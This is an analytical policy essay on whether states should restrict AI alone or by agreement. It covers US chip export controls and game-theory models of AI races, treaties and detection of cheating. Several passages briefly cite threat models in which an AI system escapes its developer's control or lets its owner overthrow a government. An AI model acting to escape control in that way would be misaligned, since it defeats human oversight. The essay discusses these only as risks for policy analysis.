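# Restricting AI alone or by agreement: when unilateral controls fail and what a multilateral regime needs

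## What a state can restrict, and what it can lose by acting alone

Governments restrict artificial intelligence (AI) under their own laws, without one another's consent. The United States limits which countries can buy the chips that run AI models. China makes developers pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public. The European Union bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children. Any state with some control over the technology can do the same.

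A state can act faster alone than by negotiating, but other states remain free to respond as they like. A rival that cannot buy chips may learn to make them, and if a state slows its own AI development, a rival may pull ahead. Critics of unilateral controls therefore argue that a state acting alone tends to accept the disadvantages of a restriction without stopping the race. Defenders reply that even a delay justifies those disadvantages, or that no agreement is available. Most of the dispute concerns the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

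### Three kinds of control

A *denial control* keeps a technology from a rival. The best-known examples are the American rules, in force since October 2022, on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has since extended them to cover chip rentals. Its newest rule, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concerns data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A state can also deny access to the models themselves, as BIS briefly did in June 2026 when it ordered the American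 developer Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of two of its models.

*Self-restraint* is a limit a state puts on its own developers, such as a licence, a mandatory test or, at the strictest, a pause in training more capable models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, compared the rules of the three largest jurisdictions. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed the filing that China requires before public release. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks, run adversarial tests and report incidents, and has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The US federal government has a voluntary 30-day pre-release review that covers cyber risks, while California has had a binding frontier safety law since January 2026.

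A *limit on domestic use* governs what people and firms inside a country may do with an AI system, whoever built it. Examples include the EU's ban on manipulative systems, China's requirement to label AI-generated content, and several American states' laws on automated hiring. Such limits affect international competition least, because a developer can obey all of them and still train stronger models. China's filing rule is close to the border between self-restraint and limits on use, since it governs what a company may offer to the public but not what it may train internally.

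### What a model depends on

Developers make an AI model by using many thousands of specialised chips to process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers. They need more chips to run the finished model for users. The chips for both jobs sit in large data centres, and their processing power is called *compute*. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) put the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's products make up over 60 percent of that total, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country.

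Few companies can make the parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on to print the finest circuits. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to make, according to the research group MacroPolo. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Engineers design the chips with software from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that the United States and its partners also control many less famous inputs. A product or step that few suppliers provide and others cannot soon replace is called a *chokepoint*. China holds some too, and Graylin and Rosenwasser note that it refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that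 electronics and weapons makers need.

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead model development. Their main Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. Stanford HAI counted 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese organisations. Many of the Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a government cannot recall it the way it can stop a shipment of chips at a port.

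### Two conditions for the worst of both worlds

The claim that acting alone gives the worst of both worlds is exact enough to test only if it names what has to go wrong. For any particular control, two conditions must both hold:

1. The control imposes a real cost on the state that adopts it.
2. The control neither usefully slows the race nor lowers the risk that all states share.

"The race" means the pressure on each developer or state to move faster and take more risk because others may get ahead. "The shared risk" is the chance of harm that would cross borders no matter who caused it, for example if an AI system escaped its developer's control or helped someone make a biological weapon.

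A control that costs little and achieves nothing does not meet the first condition and is merely wasted effort. One that costs a great deal but does slow a dangerous competition does not meet the second, and the question is then whether the slowdown is worth the cost. Both conditions also require a comparison with what would have happened without the control, which nobody can observe. Chinese developers have clearly made progress since 2022, but that alone does not show that chip controls were useless. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours the controls, argues that they were meant to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress at the frontier, not to end it (FDD, 2025). Nor does a rival's lag alone show that controls worked, because the rival might have lagged anyway.

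Denial controls cost the seller sales, and the race continues because the rival learns to do without the seller. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, takes this view of American chip policy in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025). It accepts that American firms should not sell advanced AI to the Chinese military, but calls excluding them from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

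In CNAS's *Export Controls Will Become More Effective When They Include Plurilateral Controls* (2020), the trade lawyer Kevin Wolf described how a country that withholds an item others could produce gives them a reason to invest in producing it. The target eventually gets the item, and the industry of the country that imposed the control loses the business. But he thought unilateral controls work for items that confer a military or intelligence advantage and are not widely available.

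His exception depends on *foreign availability*, meaning whether the buyer can get the item, or a good enough substitute, from a supplier not subject to the control. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), American export law as amended in 1988 prohibited unilateral national security controls except on items with no foreign availability. The present statute is milder. In *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, Congress declared that unilateral controls on widely available items "generally are less effective", and that governments should use them only to protect specific security and foreign policy interests. Because the denial version of the claim depends on supply, it may be true of one chip or machine and false of another, and this can change as competitors catch up.

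A state that restrains its own developers gives up some of its lead without reducing the danger, because somebody else builds the system they held back. Opponents of regulation in Washington call this unilateral disarmament. Amid calls from inside the industry for a slowdown, the news site Axios described companies and countries as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) qualifies that preference, describing competitors that "wish, or claim to wish" to slow down. As long as everyone is racing, outsiders cannot tell whether the wish is sincere or an excuse.

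A country or company that leads in AI might pause development and still finish first. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this a "surgical pause". If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years and spend the time on safety research and preparation without losing anything that mattered. The plan requires knowing how large the lead is and how near the danger is, and the essay acknowledges that a government or company might know neither.

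The lead may also be worth less than its defenders suppose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) asks whether giving up regulation to win an AI arms race would bring significant gains in national security. If it would not, a state that regulates gives up less security than opponents of regulation fear. On the second condition, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that safety research by one country could make every country's practices safer. A state that slows its developers and publishes what they learn may lower the shared risk even if no rival slows down, provided the rivals adopt the findings.

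Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) uses "the worst of both worlds" in a different sense, to describe an inconsistent American policy in which President Trump relaxed controls on certain advanced chips while Congress pushed to tighten them, and allied suppliers could not plan around either. Inconsistency is separate from the two conditions above, since a steady control could still meet both and an erratic one might not.

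### What the control is for

Wolf advised governments to define their objective before asking whether a control is effective. AI policy has at least four objectives, and a control can achieve one while failing another.

The most ambitious aim is to slow a rival, but even this is vaguer than it sounds. In January 2026, Washington decided to license sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though not the newest. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found it still unsettled whether American policy was meant to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions in which it develops. The difference matters because a cap fails once China passes it, while a policy of slowing may still have succeeded if China took longer to get there than it otherwise would have.

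A state may instead want time for safety work. Delaying a rival serves that goal only if developers at home don't use the extra months to go faster. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which interviewed officials, companies and analysts, recorded the argument that if the United States freely exports large computing clusters and model weights, a race between two countries could become a race among four or more, leaving everyone less room to test carefully. By that reasoning, tight controls could do some good even without slowing China, by keeping other countries out of the race.

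Keeping a weapon from an enemy is a narrower and older aim. American law has long allowed the government to withhold goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential. Such controls succeed if a particular army lacks a particular capability, even if the same country has a thriving civilian AI industry. Controls that suit this aim may be useless for another. During the last year of the Soviet Union, the National Academies panel said that measures that made sense for holding back Soviet weapons might do nothing against the spread of chemical weapons, which involved many more countries and much simpler technology.

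Finally, a government can use a control as a bargaining chip, giving it up in exchange for a concession. This aim conflicts with the others, since a control has value in a negotiation only if the government is willing to lift it. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation". Under President Trump they became part of trade talks. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, by four researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that such trading makes allies doubt the purpose of any control the United States later asks them to adopt. They fear that they will still be bearing the cost after the United States has reversed its policy. That is a serious objection for a government that hopes other countries will join its restriction, though it doesn't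 settle whether a control could win a valuable concession in a single negotiation.

Some controls only express disapproval. Wolf's example is a ban on selling police equipment to a repressive government. The government may buy the same equipment elsewhere, so the ban fails as a way to deny access, but it works as a public condemnation, which needs no partners.

### Alone, with allies or with rivals

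A control is *unilateral* if one state imposes it without agreement from the other states that matter. It is *plurilateral* if a small group of states agrees on it, usually allies or the countries that supply the item. A *multilateral regime* is a lasting set of rules and procedures that many states accept, including the rivals whose conduct is at issue.

Export-control lawyers use "multilateral" more loosely, for groups of supplier countries that agree on what to withhold from others. The main group for goods with both civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, whose members maintain common control lists by consensus. Congress had such groups in mind when it declared in the U.S. Code that multilateral controls are "most effective". But broad membership makes it harder to agree on controls. CSIS reports that Wassenaar takes three years on average to produce a new or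 revised control, and Russia, a member, can block any proposal by itself. These problems have led to interest in smaller coalitions that can move faster.

The categories also overlap. The United States claims authority over some foreign goods because their makers use American technology. It asserted control over ASML's machines on that ground until the Dutch government adopted comparable rules. The American restriction thus became a plurilateral one, partly under pressure.

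The cooperation a state needs depends on the kind of control. The United States can deny a chip to China without China's consent, but it needs the cooperation of other countries that could supply the chip. A slowdown at home reduces the danger only if China and anyone else able to build the same systems slow down too. A coalition of allies can therefore close the gaps in an export ban without helping a state that has restrained its own developers while its rival has not.

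A government considering a restriction must first consider how its rival is likely to respond, because the second condition depends on it. If it is considering denying the rival technology, it can then look at the record of the chip controls and weigh whatever delay they achieved against lost sales, lost trust and retaliation. It must also decide whether to restrain its own developers before other states agree to restrain theirs. Where acting alone falls short, governments need to build an agreement. They then have to work out which states must take part, whether states have achieved anything comparable for weapons or the environment, and which limits would let each party check that the others were complying. Even a well-designed agreement needs governments willing to sign it, and Washington and Beijing distrust each other so much that they would first need talks to build some confidence.

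## Predicting how a rival will answer

A rival may answer a restriction by holding back too, carrying on as before, or speeding up. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the response depends mainly on how much each side would gain by racing alone and how likely each side thinks the other is to hold back.

### One example, two games

Suppose two states must each choose between restraint, such as pausing the training of more capable models, and racing, which means continuing at full speed. A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, since both run more risk and neither pulls ahead. If only one restrains, it gets 0, and the state that races gets 4 in a *prisoner's dilemma* or 2 in an *assurance game*.

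| A state's own choice | Payoff if the rival restrains | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 (prisoner's dilemma) or 2 (assurance game) | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining if its rival restrains, and 1 by racing and 0 by restraining if its rival races. Racing is better either way, so the state does not need to predict what its rival will do. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained.

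In the assurance game, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, perhaps because a state that builds dangerous AI by itself can still lose control of it. Restraint is now the best answer to restraint, yielding 3 rather than 2, but racing is still the best answer to racing, yielding 1 rather than 0. If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint yields 3p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when p is 1/2 or more. A state that puts the chance at 40 percent does better on average by racing, even though both sides prefer joint restraint.

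Early detection lowers that threshold. If the restraining state detects a racing rival soon enough to restart its own programme, it loses less by restraining alone. If its payoff in that case rises from 0 to 0.5, restraint yields 0.5 + 2.5p, which equals the 1 + p from racing when p is 1/3. If detection also cuts the lone racer's payoff from 2 to 1.5, the threshold falls to 1/4.

The extra half point doesn't change the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Racing still yields 4 rather than 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 rather than 0.5 if it races. Detection therefore has to remove the gain from cheating. If the other side catches a cheater in time with probability q and then races too, the cheater gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating then yields 4 − 3q on average, which is no better than the 3 from joint restraint once q reaches 1/3. Above that point the dilemma becomes an assurance game,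 and each side again needs some confidence that the other will hold back.

A government that restrains itself alone moves first, and its rival then responds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival races and gets 4, while the restrained state gets 0, the worst-of-both-worlds outcome. In the assurance game, the rival does better by following, so self-restraint by one state leads to joint restraint without a treaty, provided the rival can see the restraint and expects it to last. The claim that self-restraint alone gives the worst of both worlds therefore assumes that the rival prefers racing alone to joint restraint. The restricting state cannot test that assumption from its own payoffs alone. If it thinks the rival more likely than not has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, its p cannot reach 1/2, and in a simultaneous choice it should race too.

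### When the choice comes round again

States can revise their choices, so they can punish cheating. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each side restrains itself until it catches the other racing, and then races permanently. Whether restraint lasts then depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a point earned next round. If δ is 0.9, that point is worth 0.9 today.

Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A cheater whom the other side detects after one round gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that restraint holds when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. If detection takes three rounds, the cheater gets 4 three times before punishment begins. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ³, so δ must be at least about 0.69. If detection takes twelve rounds, δ must be at least about 0.91. Two states that would keep an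 agreement under fast detection may therefore break it when detection is slow.

The threat of punishment also works only if there are later rounds in which to carry it out. If both sides know which round is the last, neither can threaten to punish the other for racing in it, so both race then and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round. An AI race may have a last round, but one that nobody can predict. If a state values the next round at 0.9 times the current one, and sees a 30 percent chance that somebody will win outright before it comes, its effective δ is 0.63. That is high enough to sustain restraint if detection takes one round, but not if it takes three.

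In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the repeated game to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the thinking tasks that matter to an economy or an army. They treat AGI's arrival as a single event that could come in any round and ends the game. While arrival in a given round is unlikely, restraint can last if both sides gain more from joint caution than from joint racing in the rounds before AGI arrives. As arrival becomes more likely, those interim gains count for less, until the states are weighing the prize against the danger as they would in a single round. An agreement would therefore be hardest to sustain when AGI looked closest.

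### Why a defensive step can look like an attack

A denial control can change what a rival believes as well as what it can buy. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the *security dilemma*, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe and provoke a response that leaves everyone worse off. As Abraham and colleagues summarise it, the problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive capabilities.

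The assurance game shows how this could start a race that neither side wanted. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 60 percent. It expects a payoff of 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, so it restrains. Washington then bans chip sales to protect its lead, and Beijing concludes that Washington means to win. If Beijing's estimate falls to 40 percent, it expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races, even though the payoff for each outcome is the same as before.

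AI makes such misreadings likely. The same data centre can serve a hospital or an army. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. The paper doubts that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but suggests that China might feel compelled to if Americans keep talking about a race.

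A rival might also steal research or launch an attack instead of racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider a state that expects its adversary to gain a decisive military advantage. If the state can steal the adversary's research, it keeps pace. If it cannot, it has a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the adversary's AI project is complete. On this argument, better security around a national AI project raises the risk of war by preventing theft.

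### Rivals, enmity and information

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1. At 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

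If no team knows any capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where e is enmity and n the number of teams, or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
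|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the danger here. However, extra teams make disaster less likely when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

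Knowing capabilities is also dangerous, because a team that learns a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. But at the lower enmity, knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, since a leader that can see it is far ahead has less reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

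Defenders of denial controls can use this to argue that a control that widens the gap lets the leader be more careful. If the control also makes the two sides more hostile, that hostility offsets some of the gain. The result about information is only weak evidence against treaty inspections, because the teams in this model cannot make agreements, so knowing more about one another can only affect how they race.

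In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states that trade off safety against performance when introducing a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. States may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but harder if they learn that they are close. Publishing a capability estimate could therefore reduce competition in a lopsided race and intensify it in a close one.

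*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits to deploy until it has caught up with the leader. A government with a clear lead over such a rival should therefore not expect it to respond with a reckless early deployment.

### Adding export controls and treaties

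*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, diffusion falls toward zero as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

Gan takes the main inputs, which are not estimates, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a leader at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With both countries racing, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, nearly as low as the 27 percent if both pause. The leader cannot extend a lone pause without losing the lead, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the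 chance to 7 percent. All of these results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If the follower's programme runs to completion regardless, the chance is still 79 percent after a 24-month joint pause.

Gan also models slowing the follower directly, and represents restrictions on hardware in two ways. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting its own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection of algorithms, lengthens it to 14.9. If the leader spends all the extra time pausing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 24 percent in the two hardware cases and to 18 percent with less diffusion. Denial therefore helps in this model, and keeping research secret helps more than restricting chips. However, the estimate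 favours controls by assuming that the follower is already going at full speed, so it cannot answer a control by racing harder. Gan also leaves out what the controls cost.

To study a treaty, Gan scores the outcomes for each country as 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 1 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. These scores create a prisoner's dilemma. A 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating worse than restraint on average, which is close to the one in three in the simpler example above. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so deterrence offers limited protection.

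The treaty also gets harder to keep. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks the treaty later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, and each side must pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main case, both countries still gain from the agreement up to month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the first day. If both countries commit to equal safety research, the limit moves to month 25.5.

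Rivals of similar strength have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at Gan's main monitoring cost.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the value of defecting from an agreement also depends on how quickly the defection is detected. With rapid detection, the first state to defect has about an even chance of winning the race that follows, but with slow detection its chance may be much higher. The paper sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Defecting is then worth 0.9 with an even chance of winning, which is less than keeping the agreement, and 1.62 with a 90 percent chance, which is more.

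A treaty can offer rewards as well as checks. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is moderate.

### Which game is the AI race?

Advocates of racing describe a contest that one side wins permanently. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a typical version to dispute it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If that is right, a side gains more by racing alone than by joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Critics reply that a lone racer could lose control of what it builds and end up worse off than under joint restraint.

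Abraham and colleagues reduce the dispute to one inequality. Let A be the value of developing AGI first and B the value of coming second. Let x be the chance that a cautious country still finishes first when its rival accelerates, and c the harm that both suffer if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game when it is smaller. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 2 and an assurance game when c is above 2. Joint racing remains an equilibrium even in the assurance game, because once one country accelerates, the other suffers the harm whether or not it follows, and it still prefers to be first.

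Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that a technology able to defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its maker's survival if it escaped control, that rivals might go to war to stop it, and that whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for the assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 1/9.

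They also describe a case in which a rational state races. The United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds, because that is the smaller risk. They argue that trust and verification could bring the 20 percent below 10, which would reverse the choice. Their case for an assurance game is weaker if states fear a rival's victory more than they fear their own accidents.

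A single race may contain several games. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states choose whether to race to superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance that a racing winner loses control, or to pause. Pausing here means taking every precaution at some cost in speed, so a pausing state can still win. The cost of losing control is a multiple of the value of a safe win. For evenly matched states, with everything going to the winner and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges:

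- Below a cost of about 1.6, both states race whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other will, as in the assurance game.
- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser still enjoys 30 percent of the winner's benefits, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The result changes again if the leader's advantage is twice what a rival could gain by dropping its precautions. The leader then does best to pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard races unless it puts the cost above about 3.9. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the leader still wins 82 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. Unilateral restraint therefore benefits the leader even though the rival exploits it. But Roussel and colleagues assume that the contest stops once one state succeeds,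 and they acknowledge that a loser might continue and build its own system.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two firms and think it may apply to the United States and China. In their model, the firms risk disaster once AI capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, which advances steadily. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and holding back is the only one when it is high. At risk levels in between, both are equilibria. Holding back is easier to sustain when safety knowledge advances faster, and harder when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

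Cooperation becomes possible in most of these models once the shared danger is large enough. Root (2026) reaches a similar result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* by adding risks that accumulate as states advance. But acknowledging the danger does not guarantee cooperation. Tan asks in *The Suicide Region* why the United States and China are speeding up while admitting that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Investment theory predicts that people wait when uncertainty is great, but Tan models the race as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will.

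### Facts that would decide it

Two states that are both racing could be in either game, because joint racing is an equilibrium of both. Observers could tell the games apart by seeing what a state does when it has good reason to believe its rival is holding back. Neither Washington nor Beijing has paused frontier training, so nobody has seen how the other would respond. Until one of them does, governments have to rely on indirect evidence about payoffs.

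How a rival responds depends heavily on whether a lead would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman say a decisive lead would have to come from a very rapid jump in capability and be able to overcome nuclear deterrence. Being first is worth less if rivals keep reproducing each advance within months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports doubts on both points: the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. Evidence that developers cannot reliably control their systems would make a race look more dangerous for everyone, but only if American and Chinese leaders both believed it. Roussel and colleagues show that concern is growing, but they rely largely on American polls and Western expert statements, which reveal little about the Chinese leadership's views.

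A rival's behaviour offers some clues to how it will answer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and takes the American decision to allow H200 sales to China as a sign that Washington is not racing consistently. That decision could equally reflect commercial lobbying. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Neither statement shows what the speaker would do if the other side stopped.

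The time it takes to detect a secret training run may be easier to measure than a government's motives. If inspectors could find such a run well before it produced a decisive lead, either government would gain less by racing alone, whatever their motives.

### What the models leave out

Modelers choose the payoffs, which no experiment has measured. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 percent figure from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. The models are better for estimating the direction of a change's effect than for determining the current position of the United States and China. When both restraint and racing are equilibria, the models also cannot predict which one will occur.

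Most models treat a state as one rational player, although its decisions depend on elections and on ministries and companies with their own interests. A president may prefer a short-term win to a safer decade. Abraham and colleagues assume in their basic model that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If one government thinks the danger is real and the other thinks it is a pretext, they weigh different risks and rewards, and the cautious one cannot get the other to hold back by setting an example.

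The models also tend to include only one choice, to race or to hold back, although governments can choose among many restrictions. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that states will not accept a pause they cannot verify, but that some limits benefit a state whatever its rival does. Examples include keeping a human in charge of lethal decisions and maintaining a crisis line between capitals. A government would not need to forecast its rival's answer before adopting such limits.

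The crisis line fits that description better than the rule on lethal force. A military that expects to lose if it waits for human approval may decide that automation is worth the danger. The Soviet "dead hand" system for automating nuclear launch decisions is a precedent.

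## Testing whether chip controls slow the other side

The American chip controls are the best test so far of a denial control on AI, because they have been in force for more than four years, they restrict something every developer needs, and several groups have estimated how much compute each side has. China has far less compute than the United States, yet its best models trail the American ones only slightly. Defenders of the controls stress the gap in compute, while critics stress how small the gap between the models is.

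### How the rules changed

In October 2022, BIS began to require licences to sell chips to China if they exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia redesigned its chips for the Chinese market, keeping the processing power and slowing the data exchange. In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and set limits on total processing power and on processing power relative to the chip's area, so the redesigned chips needed licences too. By then Chinese companies had legally bought many of the redesigned chips. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train V3, the model underlying the chatbot that made the company famous in January 2025.

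Nvidia next designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 and the H20 itself in April 2025. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Washington then let H20 sales resume, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that China could also buy the much stronger H200. BIS has considered H200 licences case by case since January 2026, but has kept Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, off limits.

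None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting time on chips in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Its licence requirement covers data centres that serve companies from any country under an American arms embargo, including China, and applies if the seller knows about the arrangement. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" computing power at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. That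 is about 760 H100s, which is small for a modern AI data centre. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and a later change of customers can trigger the requirement even if the original sale was legal. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is American-owned. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have TSMC manufacture their products.

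### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress wants to put part of this policy into law, where a president could not reverse it alone. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop the GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip measure, from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three new measures to the next defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

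All three are in the House's final text, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of them, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines and allied suppliers. The other two concern chips:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes it. The Commerce Department would also have to require licences for remote access.
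- **The Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

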